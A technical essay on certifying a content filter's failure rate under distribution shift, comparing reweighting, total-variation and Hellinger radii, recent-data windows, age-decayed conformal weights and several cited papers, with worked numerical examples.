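When hard requests grow from 10% to 30% of traffic and nothing else changes, each hard reply in the calibration set has to stand for three times as many replies as before. Its weight is 0.30/0.10 = 3, and the weight of a routine reply is 0.70/0.90 = 0.78. In general, the weight w(x) of a case with input x is its likelihood ratio, meaning the probability of x under P_t divided by its probability under P_0. Under covariate shift, the current risk equals the average of weight times loss under P_0. For the filter this gives

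(64 × 3 + 36 × 0.78) / 2,000 = 11%

which is the risk under the new mix. The company needs unlabelled traffic to work out the weights, but no new verdicts.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) brought this idea into conformal prediction. The researchers predicted the noise of aircraft wing sections from 1,503 measurements, using intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. On a test sample skewed towards certain inputs, the ordinary intervals contained it only 82.2% of the time. Weighted intervals raised this to 90.8%, averaged over 5,000 random splits of the data. The researchers knew the weights exactly because they had created the skew.

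The weighted intervals' coverage also varied more between splits, because unequal weights reduce the amount of information in the data. Tibshirani and colleagues describe this with a common rule of thumb, the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the filter, this is 2,000² / (200 × 3² + 1,800 × 0.78²), or about 1,385. The formula uses only the weights, so it can overstate the effective sample size for a particular loss. In this case, 64 of the 100 failures have weight 3, and the standard error of the 11% estimate is 1.2 points, about what an ordinary sample of 680 replies would give.

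*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) has a more extreme example, in which the likelihood ratio is about 21 for one group and about 0.99 for all other inputs. These ratios imply that the group grew from roughly 0.05% of cases to 1%. With 2,000 calibration cases, the effective sample size would be about 1,670, although only about one of the 2,000 would come from that group. Bounds that scale with the largest weight go to the other extreme and treat the calibration set as if it were 21 times smaller.

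### From a weighted estimate to a certificate

In their work on conformal risk control, Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the weighting to any loss that never rises with the threshold λ. When a case with input x arrives, they choose the smallest λ that satisfies

(Σ w(X_i) · L_i(λ) + w(x) · B) / (Σ w(X_i) + w(x)) ≤ α

where L_i(λ) is the loss on calibration case i and B is the largest possible loss. If the next request is a hard one, the filter's weighted failures may total at most 197. They now total 220, so the company has to tighten the filter until it catches, for example, eight more of the 64 hard replies it missed. As in the unweighted version, the guarantee is an average over calibration sets.

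Almeida, Bravo and colleagues (2025) provide the high-probability version in *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*. They run Learn then Test on the weighted losses. Since a weighted failure can count as 3 or as 0.78, they use the Waudby-Smith–Ramdas bound instead of the exact bound.

They compare this with rejection sampling, which Park and colleagues proposed for this purpose in 2022. Rejection sampling keeps each calibration case with probability w(x)/w_max, where w_max is the largest weight, so the remaining cases are a sample from the new distribution. The exact binomial bound then applies again, but on average only a fraction 1/w_max of the cases remains. For the filter, all 200 hard replies would remain, along with about 467 of the 1,800 routine ones.

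Almeida and colleagues tested both methods on bank fraud data, which they split into three groups by the client's credit risk without looking at the labels, so that only the distribution of the inputs differed. They aimed to flag at most 5% of legitimate cases as fraud, with 95% confidence. When they ignored the shift, the false-alarm rate for the high-risk group was twice that limit, while the thresholds for the other two groups were needlessly strict. Both methods kept the rate within the limit almost everywhere, and weighting the losses let less fraud through than rejection sampling did.

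The same approach works for label shift. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) builds the weights from likelihood ratios in both cases. If harmful replies grow from 20% to 50% of traffic, each harmful reply gets a weight of 2.5. The company must then estimate, without verdicts, the new share of harmful replies. Priye and colleagues' system fell below its target precision at this step.

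### How reweighting fails

In practice the company has to estimate the weights. Suppose it finds 150 hard requests in an unlabelled sample of 500. The true share could plausibly be from 26% to 34%, which puts the risk between 9.8% and 12.2% even if the failure rates for each kind of request are right. δ does not account for this uncertainty unless the company includes it, for example by using part of δ for an upper bound on the share of hard requests.

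That is easy with two kinds of request but much harder when inputs are whole texts or images. Almeida and colleagues note that an existing method for bounding the weights requires a smoothness constant and a number of bins but gives no guidance on choosing either. They therefore treat their estimated weights as accurate, and suspect that errors in the weights explain why one of their fraud groups exceeded the 5% limit by about a quarter of a percentage point. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* extends its analysis to estimated ratios.

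Reweighting also requires that any input that can occur in use could have occurred in the calibration set, a condition that *KMM-CP* (2026) states explicitly. Suppose 5% of replies are now in a language that the pilot never included. Reweighting cannot account for these replies, because the company has no old replies in that language to weight. It can still assume the worst case, in which all the new-language replies are failures. If the other 95% resemble the pilot, the upper bound becomes 0.95 × 5.9% + 5%, or 10.6%, and the filter no longer passes.

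Concept shift does not change the weights. After the painkiller finding, every weight is still 1 and the estimate is still 5%, but the true risk is 10.4%.

Almeida and colleagues encountered concept shift in a second experiment, where a classifier trained on six styles of image, including photographs and sketches, was applied to one style at a time. With a risk limit of 10%, the weighted methods controlled the risk for only two of the six styles, though for the other four they brought it closer to the limit than no correction did. Rejection sampling discards data, which makes it more conservative and so protects against shifts that the weights miss. The more data-efficient method lacks this protection and can make such violations worse.

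### The worst case within a given distance

A company that doesn't know what kind of change to expect can instead limit its size. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. "The filter fails" is an event, so its probability can change by at most this distance. For a graded loss, the expected loss is the average, over all levels u from 0 to 1, of the probability that the loss exceeds u. Each of these probabilities can change by at most the distance, so their average can too. For any loss between 0 and 1, therefore,

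R_t ≤ R_0 + TV(P_0, P_t)

The distance has to cover inputs and verdicts together. When hard requests grow from 10% to 30% of traffic, the distance is 20 points, so the bound allows a risk of 25%, although the true risk is 11%. The bound is higher because it has to allow for a fifth of traffic moving from replies that the filter always gets right to replies that it always gets wrong. Here, that fifth moved from requests with a 2% failure rate to requests with a 32% failure rate.

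The same bound is exact for the painkiller finding, where 5.4% of all replies went from harmless to harmful and the filter let them all through. The distance is 5.4 points, so the bound is 5% plus 5.4 points, or 10.4%, which equals the true risk.

The company turns the inequality into a certificate by adding its chosen radius to the upper bound on the reference risk. The exact bound of 5.9% is 4.1 points below the 10% limit, so the company can state, with 95% confidence, that the risk is at most 10% under every distribution within 4.1 points of P_0. A radius of 5 points would require a stricter filter, with at most 83 failures in the 2,000 replies.

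Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a total variation bound for conformal risk control that holds for arbitrary sequences of cases, but the bound sums the distance between each calibration case and the new one. With 2,000 calibration cases at a distance of 0.2 each, the sum is 400, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1. If the new case is independent of the calibration set, the simple inequality applies and adds only 0.2.

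The company can also combine the two methods by reweighting for the mix of requests, which it can observe, and keeping a small radius for changes in verdicts. Almeida and colleagues point out that after reweighting, the risk can exceed its limit by at most the distance between the true new distribution and the reweighted one. If at most 2% of verdicts had changed, the 11% estimate would become 13%, well below the 25% from the radius alone.

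### Other measures of distance

Hellinger distance compares the square roots of probabilities. Its square, H², is 1 minus the sum of √(p · q) over all outcomes, where p and q are the probabilities under the two distributions. Sorting cases into failures and successes cannot increase the distance, so for a loss of 0 or 1 the highest possible failure rate is

sin²( arcsin √R_0 + arccos(1 − H²) )

as long as the sum in brackets is no more than a right angle. For the change in the mix of requests, H is 0.18 and the bound is 21.6%, somewhat better than 25%. For the painkiller finding, H is 0.23 and the bound is 27.8%, much worse than the exact 10.4% from total variation. Hellinger distance counts it as a large change when outcomes appear that had no probability before, and a radius that large also admits far more damaging changes.

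Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024) used Hellinger distance in an early certificate for language models, *C-RAG*. They studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up relevant documents and answers with them in its prompt. A typical loss is 1 minus ROUGE, a score for word overlap with a reference answer. They present their result as the first guarantee on generation risk under distribution shift that covers any bounded loss, even one that does not fall as a setting becomes stricter.

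The certified risk in *C-RAG* rises with the radius and remains informative up to a radius of about 0.2. Kang and colleagues found that the bounds held under shift on four datasets and came as close as 0.001 to the observed risk. They also prove that retrieval lowers the certified risk, but only for a simplified one-layer model. Users still have to choose the radius, and a low risk means only that the answers resemble the reference texts.

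Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that cases would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It suits shifts that change many cases slightly. If every user began to phrase requests slightly differently, few texts would recur word for word. The total variation distance could then approach its maximum of 1 while the Wasserstein distance stayed small.

A Wasserstein bound requires a loss that cannot jump when a case changes slightly, but the filter's loss jumps at the cut-off because the filter blocks harmful replies just above it and passes those just below. The company can solve this by adding a margin. Suppose it counts every harmful reply that scores below the cut-off plus 0.1 as a failure, and finds 130 of these in the calibration set, or 6.5%. If new phrasings lower harm scores by 0.002 on average and verdicts stay the same, at most 0.002/0.1 = 2% of replies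 can have fallen by 0.1 or more. The risk is then at most 6.5% + 2% = 8.5%, before any allowance for sampling error.

### Separate certificates for known populations

If the company knows which kinds of request to expect, it can bound the failure rate for each kind separately. With δ split equally between routine and hard requests, the exact upper bounds are 2.8% for routine requests and 39% for hard ones. If a share s of requests is hard, the risk is at most (1 − s) × 2.8% + s × 39%, which stays within the 10% limit until s reaches about 20%.

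The table compares this with the other methods. For the two distance methods, it assumes the company happened to choose exactly the right radius. All the figures include sampling error. The reweighting row uses rejection sampling with known weights and a typical draw.

| Method | Upper bound with 30% hard requests (true risk 11%) | Highest share of hard requests that passes | Upper bound after the painkiller finding (true risk 10.4%) |
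|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 13% | 21% | 5.9%, false |
| Separate bounds for each kind | 14% | 20% | 6.4%, false |
| Total variation radius | 26% | 14% | 11% |
| Hellinger radius | 23% | 15% | 30% |

The company could also set a separate threshold for each kind of request so that both kinds, and therefore every possible mix, stay within the limit. But with only 200 hard replies, the filter could fail on at most 11 of them, compared with 64 now.

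In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built a system like this for language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the department that should handle a customer's message. It gives each decision a risk score and abstains when the score is above a cut-off. Each known population, or regime, has its own cut-off, certified by fixed sequence testing with the exact binomial bound at δ = 10%. The system assigns each input to the regime whose reference inputs are closest. If none is close enough, it uses the stricter of two cut-offs, one certified on the original data and the other on two stand-in datasets chosen to represent a shift.

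The guarantee applies only within a regime whose calibration and test cases are exchangeable. Saeed and colleagues say that no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts, so for those they report how often the measured error rate on answered inputs exceeded the 10% risk limit. They tested two sizes of the Qwen3 model in nine shifted environments with three random seeds, for 27 tests per model.

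| Rule | Tests over the limit, small model | Tests over the limit, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest option probability, one cut-off | 15 of 27 | 5 of 27 |
| Learned score, one cut-off | 5 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| *SHIFT-JEV* score with routing | 4 of 27 | 6 of 27 |
| *SHIFT-JEV* score, stricter cut-off for every input | 3 of 27 | 2 of 27 |

Routing made little difference, because the cut-off from the stand-in data was rarely the stricter one. Using the stricter cut-off for all inputs gave the fewest violations, but the larger model then answered 52.7% of shifted inputs, down from 60.1%. Saeed and colleagues found this rule only after looking at the results and say it needs confirmation. The 27 tests share items across seeds, so they provide less evidence than 27 independent tests would.

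With a limit of 5%, the system had no violations, but only because it abstained on almost everything. Few of its calibration sets were large enough to certify an error rate that low.

The system can add a regime when labelled data arrive. Saeed and colleagues certified each new cut-off on 160 cases. On a dataset of requests with many possible intents, the small model answered 44.5% of inputs and got 4.5% of those wrong. On financial news it answered only 1.2% and got 40% of those wrong, though that was only two errors in five answers. The larger model answered 7.3% of the financial news inputs and got 27% of those wrong, or about six errors in 22 answers. If the true error rate were 10%, that many errors would occur less than 2% of the time. Saeed and colleagues call certification on so few cases fragile.

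### When the drift continues

A fixed radius covers a single displacement from P_0, however fast it happens. It suits traffic that fluctuates around a stable average. If only the share of hard requests changes, moving between 8% and 13% with the school year, the distribution stays within the 4.1-point radius.

Drift that continues in one direction eventually exceeds the certificate's radius. If the share of hard requests rises by half a point a month, the distance passes 4.1 points in the ninth month. The true risk is then only about 6.4% and would not reach the limit until almost three years after launch. But if the drift consists of harmless replies becoming failures, the same distance uses up the whole allowance. The company can't tell from the distance alone which is happening. If it also assumes a maximum drift rate, it can convert the radius into an expiry date.

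The inequality also gives a lower bound on how far the distribution moved when a failure rate changes. In the data of Chrysidis and colleagues, the share of AI-generated images that the detector RINE caught fell by 35 percentage points in under three years. Sampling error aside, the distribution of those images therefore moved by at least that much, which is more than any radius compatible with a 10% limit could have covered.

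Unlabelled traffic can show that the distribution has moved outside the radius, because the distance between the two input distributions is never larger than the distance between the two joint distributions of inputs and verdicts. It can't confirm that the distribution is still inside, because the verdicts may have changed too.

Reweighting copes better with a continuing change in the mix, because the company can recompute the weights each day. But the data become less informative as the drift continues. The filter's effective sample size is about 720 when 50% of requests are hard. It drops to about 250 when 90% are hard, because nearly all the weight is then on the 200 old hard replies. Separate thresholds avoid this problem as long as the kinds of request stay the same, but a new kind needs new labels.

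### Rare and severe failures

One objection to distance-based certificates is that they provide little information about the most serious failures. Suppose one reply in 100,000 gives a user workable instructions for making a poison, and the filter lets it through. Within a total variation radius of 4.1 points, the rate of such replies could rise to 4.1%, about 4,100 times as high. The overall certificate would still hold because it limits only the total failure rate, in which a rude reply and a recipe for poison count equally.

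A limit on the weights protects much better against this. If no kind of case becomes more than three times as common, the risk of any failure can at most triple, because the weighted average can't exceed three times the unweighted one. The poison instructions would then occur at most three times in 100,000 replies. But the limit no longer holds if new kinds of case appear, as when someone invents a trick for getting past the filter. The company would also struggle to certify the starting rate. Even if none of the 2,000 replies contained such instructions, the exact upper bound would be 0.15%, or 150 in 100,000.

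The main argument for a radius is that it needs no new labels and no knowledge of what kind of change is coming. Until reviewers judge new replies, it is the only method in this section that offers any protection against something like the painkiller finding. It makes sense when each failure does modest harm and the total number of failures is what matters. Poison instructions need their own test and a much lower limit.

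The protection would also make the filter block more harmless replies, even if the drift never came. A 5-point radius cuts the number of failures permitted in the calibration set from 177 to 83, so the company would have to run the stricter filter from the first day.

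## Certificates computed from recent data

A company that keeps labelling replies after launch can base its certificate on its newest labels instead of correcting the old ones. Suppose reviewers judge 2,000 randomly chosen replies every month. If the distribution never changed, the company would do best to pool all its labels. If the distribution drifts slowly, old labels misrepresent today's traffic, but using only the newest ones gives a noisier estimate, so the company has to decide how many months of labels to use.

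### How many recent cases to use

Let the drift rate Δ be the largest possible total variation distance between the distributions of consecutive labelled cases. A case from k steps ago then comes from a distribution at most kΔ away from today's, so its chance of failure differs from today's risk by at most kΔ. Over the last w cases, the average difference is at most Δ(w + 1)/2, or roughly Δw/2.

The company also has to allow for sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality requires independent cases, but they don't have to share a distribution, so it still applies. With probability at least 1 − δ,

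R_t ≤ (failure rate in the last w cases) + Δw/2 + √( ln(1/δ) / 2w )

The drift term grows with w and the sampling term shrinks. Setting the derivative of their sum to zero gives the best window:

w = ( ln(1/δ) / 2Δ² )^(1/3)

For Δ = 0.00001 and δ = 5%, this is about 2,470 cases. With this Δ and 2,000 labels a month, the distribution can move by up to 2 percentage points a month.

| Most recent cases used | Allowance for drift (points) | Allowance for sampling error (points) | Total margin (points) |
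|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| 2,470 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| 5,000 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 6.2 |
| 72,000 (three years) | 36.0 | 0.5 | 36.5 |

If the filter failed on 5% of the last 2,470 replies, the upper bound on its current risk is 8.7%, and it passes. It would pass with an observed rate of up to 6.3%. Using a window half or twice the best length adds about half a percentage point to the margin, so a rough guess at Δ is good enough for choosing w. But the margin also depends on Δ, so the bound can be false if the true drift is faster than the company assumed.

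Late verdicts widen the margin. If reviewers are always 500 labelled cases behind, every case in the window is 500 places older than the formula assumes, which adds 500Δ, or half a point, to the margin.

Suppose that hard requests grow from 10% to 30% of traffic at 2 points a month, which is as fast as this Δ allows. After ten months the filter's risk is 11%. The failure rate is about 10.6% in the last 2,470 replies, but still 5% in the 2,000 replies from before launch. The certificate from the recent window is also cautious, because the bound allows for the worst drift of this speed. The filter would stop passing after about three months, when its true risk is 6.7%, although the risk doesn't reach 10% until the ninth month.

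### Why the margin has a floor

At the best window, the sampling term is exactly twice the drift term, and the total margin is

1.5 × ( Δ · ln(1/δ) / 2 )^(1/3)

Because the margin scales with the cube root of Δ, halving it requires drift that is eight times slower, and cutting it from 3.7 points to 0.37 requires drift that is a thousand times slower. Under a fixed distribution, Δ is zero and the margin tends to zero as labels accumulate, but with any positive Δ, more labels stop reducing it once the window is full, because using more cases would mean including ones that are too old.

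The company can reduce the margin by labelling faster, since Δ is measured per labelled case. With eight times as many labels a month, the distribution moves an eighth as far between labels, and the margin halves. Under a fixed distribution, the same increase would cut the margin by almost two-thirds.

A bound suited to low failure rates would also help, bringing the margin below 2 points for a filter that fails about 5% of the time. The margin would still shrink only with the cube root of Δ, because slow drift is hard to detect. Suppose the filter's risk either stayed at 5% or began to climb 1,000 labelled replies ago and has now reached 6%. The company would expect 50 failures among those replies in the first case and 55 in the second, and chance alone moves the count by about 7 either way. In general, drift is hard to detect until Δw is comparable to 1/√w. This happens when w is around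 Δ^(−2/3), and by then the risk may have moved by around Δ^(1/3).

### Weights that fade with age

With a fixed window, a case counts fully until the day it drops out. The company could instead let each case count for less as it ages. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, worked out what such weights guarantee for conformal prediction with a target rate of 1 − α. Each calibration case i gets a weight w_i between 0 and 1, and the new case gets a weight of 1. Dividing by the total of all the weights gives normalised weights w̃_i. Then

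P(the set contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃_i · d_i

where d_i is the total variation distance between the whole sequence of cases and the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped.

The ordinary proof relies on the new case being equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases. Barber and colleagues instead draw a case at random, choosing case i with probability w̃_i, and swap it with the new one. If no swap changes the distribution of the sequence, the guarantee is exact. Otherwise, it weakens by at most the average change that the swap makes to that distribution.

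This holds for any data, even when cases depend on each other. When they are independent, d_i is at most twice the distance between the distribution of case i and that of the new case. Barber and colleagues also prove a tighter version that compares prediction errors instead of full cases. With that version, a change in conversation topics that did not affect the errors would not weaken the guarantee.

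The weights have to be fixed before seeing the data, unlike the likelihood ratios used to correct for covariate shift. Weights that decrease with the age of the data can protect against unknown changes of any kind, provided the changes are small over the period that carries most of the weight. If nothing has changed, the weights don't weaken the guarantee, because every d_i is zero.

Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, extended the result to any bounded loss that never rises with the threshold λ. For a loss between 0 and B, they choose the smallest λ that satisfies

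( Σ w_i · L_i(λ) + B ) / ( Σ w_i + 1 ) ≤ α

and prove that the expected loss on the next case is at most α + B · Σ w̃_i · d_i. With equal weights, the rule is ordinary conformal risk control.

For the filter with Δ = 0.00001, we use the factor of two for independent cases. Equal weights on the last 2,000 replies give a penalty of 2 percentage points, so the expected loss is at most 12%. If we instead weight each case by 0.99 to the power of its age, the weights of a long history add up to 99, and the penalty falls to 0.2 points.

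These weights lower the penalty but make the risk estimate noisier. The effective sample size is about 200, so an estimate of a 10% risk has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for 2,000 equally weighted cases. The guarantee covers only the average risk over possible calibration sets, so it doesn't account for this noise. A company that calibrates one filter once might end up with a risk of 13%, even though the rule's average risk is close to 10%.

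### Why the weights decay exponentially

Barber and colleagues suggested weights of the form ρ^age, with ρ slightly below 1, but left the best choice open. Farinhas and colleagues give a reason for this form. Minimising the penalty alone would put zero weight on every calibration case, so they add an entropy term that rewards spreading the weight evenly. The solution gives case i a weight proportional to exp(−c · d_i), where c depends on how much the user values an even spread. If the distance d_i grows in proportion to age, exp(−c · d_i) has the form ρ^age.

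The argument supports exponential weights but doesn't determine their parameter ρ. The window calculation can supply a value, because exponential weights have nearly the same average age and effective sample size as a plain window of 2/(1 − ρ) cases, and so give nearly the same margin under steady drift. A window of 2,470 cases corresponds to ρ = 0.9992. The value 0.99 corresponds to a window of about 200 cases, which would be best if the distribution moved about 40 times faster than in the example.

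### Tests on synthetic data, electricity and questions

Farinhas and colleagues first tested their rule on streams of 2,000 synthetic cases. For each case, the system predicted which of ten labels applied, and the loss was the share of true labels it missed, with a limit of 20%. The relation between inputs and labels stayed fixed in one version, changed abruptly at cases 500 and 1,500 in another, and changed gradually over the whole stream in a third. The inputs had the same distribution throughout, so the changes were concept shift.

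They used every second case for calibration, with weights of 0.99 to the power of age, and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Stream | Average loss, equal weights | Average loss, fading weights |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 19.1% | 18.1% |
| Two abrupt changes | 24.6% | 19.6% |
| Gradual drift | 22.5% | 18.2% |

Fading weights kept the average loss within the limit in all three streams. About one point of the improvement is unrelated to drift, because the weighted rule was also about one point stricter when the distribution did not change. It is stricter because fading reduces the total weight on the data, which gives the hypothetical worst case in the formula more weight.

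These are averages over the whole stream, so they are closer to a running risk than to a current one. Just after an abrupt change, nearly all the weight is still on cases from before it. If every case is used for calibration, the old cases hold about 60% of the weight after 50 new cases and 5% after 300. Under the theorem, the expected loss can exceed the limit by as much as those shares if the old and new distributions don't overlap. In the experiment, the weighted rule brought the loss back to the limit faster after each change than the unweighted rule did, but it didn't prevent the initial rise.

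The second test used 3,444 records of electricity transfer between two Australian states. The system predicted an interval for each transfer, and the loss was how far the true value fell outside it, on a scale where the limit was 0.05. Midway through the period, the transfers became noisier. The unweighted rule then chose intervals that were too narrow, and its loss exceeded the limit, while the weighted rule's loss stayed close to it. When Farinhas and colleagues shuffled the records, which makes them exchangeable, all the methods performed about equally well. This is good evidence that the order of the data caused the difference. Weighting recent data when fitting the predictor also let the system meet the limit with narrower intervals on average.

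The third test, on answering factual questions, has little to do with drift. Farinhas and colleagues split the questions at random 1,000 times and gave more weight to calibration questions that resembled the new one. The weighted and unweighted rules both had an average loss of 0.30, equal to the limit, but the weighted rule needed slightly smaller sets of candidate answers, 23.0 on average instead of 24.6. The main theorem doesn't cover these weights because they depend on the data, but a version with a less convenient penalty does.

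The three tests show that fading weights can keep losses near the limit on particular streams, though none of them measures the penalty term. The theorem gives a bound for any stream, but it depends on distances the user doesn't know.

### Choosing the window without knowing the drift rate

Learning theorists faced the same problem when they studied how well a classifier can perform if its training data drift. As Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) recount in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, a line of work including Bartlett's 1992 paper assumed a known upper limit Δ on how far the distribution moves per step. By 1998, Long had shown that a learner can then achieve an error within order (νΔ)^(1/3) of the best available classifier's, and no method can improve on that rate. Here ν is the VC dimension, which measures how rich the set of possible classifiers is. Certifying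 one filter is easier than choosing among many, so ν matters less, but the same cube root of Δ appears in the window calculation.

Mazzetto and Upfal call a known limit on the drift unrealistic, and their algorithm does without one. For a single filter it works like this:

1. Start with the newest labelled case, so that the window size r is 1.
2. Compare the failure rate in the last r cases with the rate in the last 2r.
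3. If the two differ by no more than four times an allowance for sampling error, double r and repeat. Otherwise, stop and use the last r cases.

The algorithm only checks whether including older data changes the answer by more than chance would explain, and it never estimates the drift. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting error is within a constant factor of the best error bound that any window could give. This result solved a problem that Hanneke and Yang posed in 2019.

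The cases must still be independent, and the user must know constants that describe how fast sampling error shrinks. A more serious obstacle to certification is that the error bound includes the largest distance between today's distribution and any other in the window, which nobody knows. The company gets an estimate that is about as good as possible but can't quantify its accuracy. No refinement of the method can change this, because the labels up to midnight are compatible with any risk after midnight.

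The constants also make the proof hard to use at the scale of the filter. With standard values for a loss between 0 and 1 and δ = 5%, the algorithm at r = 2,048 stops only if the two failure rates differ by more than 36 points. If the filter's risk had jumped from 5% to 60% 2,048 labelled replies ago, the rates would be about 60% and 32.5%, and the algorithm would double the window. The sampling part of the proved error bound, which is 21 times the allowance, falls below 10 points only at around 780,000 replies. Mazzetto and Upfal aimed to prove the right convergence rate. A practitioner would choose smaller constants, but the theorem wouldn't cover them.

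In their analysis, the error depends on how far each old distribution is from today's, so movement that reverses itself doesn't accumulate. This is useful even when the company sets the window by hand. If the share of hard requests swings between 8% and 13% with the school year, the distribution may move a total of 10 points a year but never be more than 5 points from its current position. A bound based on Δw/2 would count all of that movement, including the part that reverses.

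Later work refines the choice of window. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) estimates the sampling error from the data as well, which gives tighter bounds when the distribution is simple. This could help a company track its mix of request types. Han, Huang and Wang (2024) address the task closest to certification, which is assessing a given model under temporal shift. Their method also chooses its window without knowing Δ. Like any method based on recent labels, it can describe current data only if they resemble the newest labelled cases.

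### Agents that use tools

In *ToolChain-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) try to extend these ideas to AI agents that retrieve documents, call tools and then answer. Such an agent can fail at any step, and a fluent final answer may hide an earlier mistake. They therefore treat a complete run as one case, which counts as a failure if any step failed. The agent stops or asks for help when the run's risk score exceeds a threshold.

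They prove that ordinary conformal risk control works for whole runs if past and future runs are exchangeable, however strongly the steps within a run depend on each other. For drift, they weight past runs by their similarity to current ones instead of by age. With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk is then at most

α + L · W

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the current runs and the weighted past runs, each described by a list of features, and L is the most that the risk can change per unit of distance. That such an L exists is an assumption. It fails if the features miss something that matters, such as a tool that has begun to return wrong results in the usual format.

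L and W are unknown, and Opoku and Banahene's estimates of both can be too low. They take L from the 90th percentile of the slopes seen in past data, so one slope in ten was steeper. They estimate W by the distance between the average features of the two groups, which never exceeds the Wasserstein distance and can be far below it. Opoku and Banahene present the result as a warning signal, not an exact guarantee under drift.

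In an audit on simulated data with a risk limit of 8%, the median estimated margin after the shift was 67.5 points, which makes the bound almost useless. The measured risk was only 0.3%, but the agent stopped 97.7% of its runs, and a stopped run counts as a loss of zero. If 2.3% of all runs were accepted and 0.3% were accepted failures, then about 13% of the accepted runs failed.

The gap is larger in the live test, where an agent searched public Wikipedia passages and used a simple counting tool. After the shift, the measured risk was 5.5% with the full method, against 35.5% for a rule that scored only the final answer and 22.9% for a rule that scored whole runs without adapting to drift. The agent stopped 86.4% of runs. By the same calculation, about 40% of the runs it completed were failures, so the 8% limit would mislead a user who sees only completed runs.

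The proof for drift probably didn't apply in that test either. It requires the weighted failure rate on past runs to be below α by a margin for sampling error. The effective sample size averaged 321, and with δ = 5% the margin would exceed 8 percentage points if the method compared more than three candidate thresholds. In that case, even an agent that stopped every run would not meet the condition. The experiments support the more modest claim that scoring every step catches failures that aren't visible in the final answer. They used scripted agents with no language model, so they provide little evidence of how often such failures occur in commercial products.

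### Bounding how much the risk varies

Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, asks how much the risk of an unchanged model can fluctuate while its inputs drift. The first step is a classical inequality. If r(t) is the risk at time t, its variance over a period of length T satisfies

Var(r) ≤ (T/π²) ∫ r′(t)² dt

A risk can't vary much unless it changes quickly at some point. For example, if the filter's risk climbs steadily from 5% to 11%, its standard deviation over the period is 1.7 percentage points, and the inequality's upper bound is 1.9.

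The second step bounds the rate of change r′(t) by properties of the model. The model's Jacobian is the table of slopes of its output with respect to each input. Multiplying it by the velocity of the inputs gives the speed at which drift moves the output. Drift is therefore dangerous only when the model's output changes steeply in the direction of the drift. Landers proves that the variance of the risk is at most a constant times the accumulated square of this product.

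The theorem bounds the variance of the risk but not its level, so a filter with a constant 50% failure rate satisfies any such bound. To certify a limit of 10%, the company would still need labels to establish the average risk. The theorem also requires the risk to change smoothly as the inputs change, so it suits a sensor whose readings drift gradually better than a filter with a sharp cut-off.

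The bound also assumes that the risk changes no faster than the model's output, up to a constant factor. This assumption can fail even under pure covariate shift. If traffic moves towards topics where more replies are harmful, the filter's scores may stay the same while its failures increase. Landers tested this with simulated data in which the outcome became more or less likely as the input moved. The bound based on the Jacobian alone failed in all 400 of these runs, while a second bound with an added term for the change in outcomes held in all of them. The added term depends on how outcomes vary with inputs. Landers knew this because he had written the simulation, but a company would have to learn it from labels.

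The practical result is a training method that flattens a model along the directions in which the inputs are likely to drift. In the main field test, a classifier identified five gases using readings from 16 chemical sensors that aged over three years. Landers trained and tuned it on the first five batches of data and tested it on the last five.

| Training method | Accuracy on later batches | Variance of the loss over time |
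|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 57.6% | 0.646 |
| Flattened along four expected drift directions | 68.0% | 0.340 |
| Flattened equally in all directions | 50.3% | 0.021 |

The model with the steadiest loss was also the least accurate. The four drift directions did better than ten random sets of four directions, which suggests that knowing the direction of drift helped. Results were weaker on other data. On air-quality data, with directions estimated only from earlier data, the method reduced the variance in just four of ten repetitions. On a city's power consumption, it helped in most repetitions, but so did random directions. These experiments test the training method, and none of the field tests produces a certified limit on the risk.

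### Risk as a hidden state

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose to estimate a system's risk continually. They treat the risk as a hidden state with three slowly changing parts, which they attribute to the system's training data, hardware and model, and a fourth part that describes the fast exchange between the system and its users. At each step, a statistical model predicts the next interaction, compares the prediction with what happens, and updates its estimate of the hidden state. If an estimated risk exceeds its budget, a controller intervenes, for instance by disabling a tool or requiring human approval.

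A hidden-state model could in principle improve on a window, which weights cases only by age. The model could learn that risk usually rises after a certain kind of update and raise its estimate before many failures are observed. But it would have to learn the pattern of drift correctly from past data, and a wrong model can give a wrong estimate with little reported uncertainty.

The theorem closest to a certificate covers the next T steps. It states that all three risks stay within their budgets throughout, with probability at least 1 − δ, under two main conditions:

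- The estimated probability of each violation is correct to within a known error.
- The controller keeps these probabilities so low that, with the error included, they add up to at most δ.

The proof then needs little more than adding up the probabilities. Most of the difficulty lies in the first condition, because a company with correct violation probabilities would already have most of what a certificate provides. Banerjee and Raju state that these conditions have to be established for each deployment.

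Checking them would be difficult. With δ = 5% and a horizon of 30 days, an even split over three risks allows each risk a 0.056% probability of violation per day. To confirm a rate that low with 95% confidence, a company would need about 5,400 independent observations without a violation. The three risks are also hidden by design, so the company can't observe violations directly. The division into data, hardware and model is a bookkeeping convention, and Banerjee and Raju say it does not identify separate causes.

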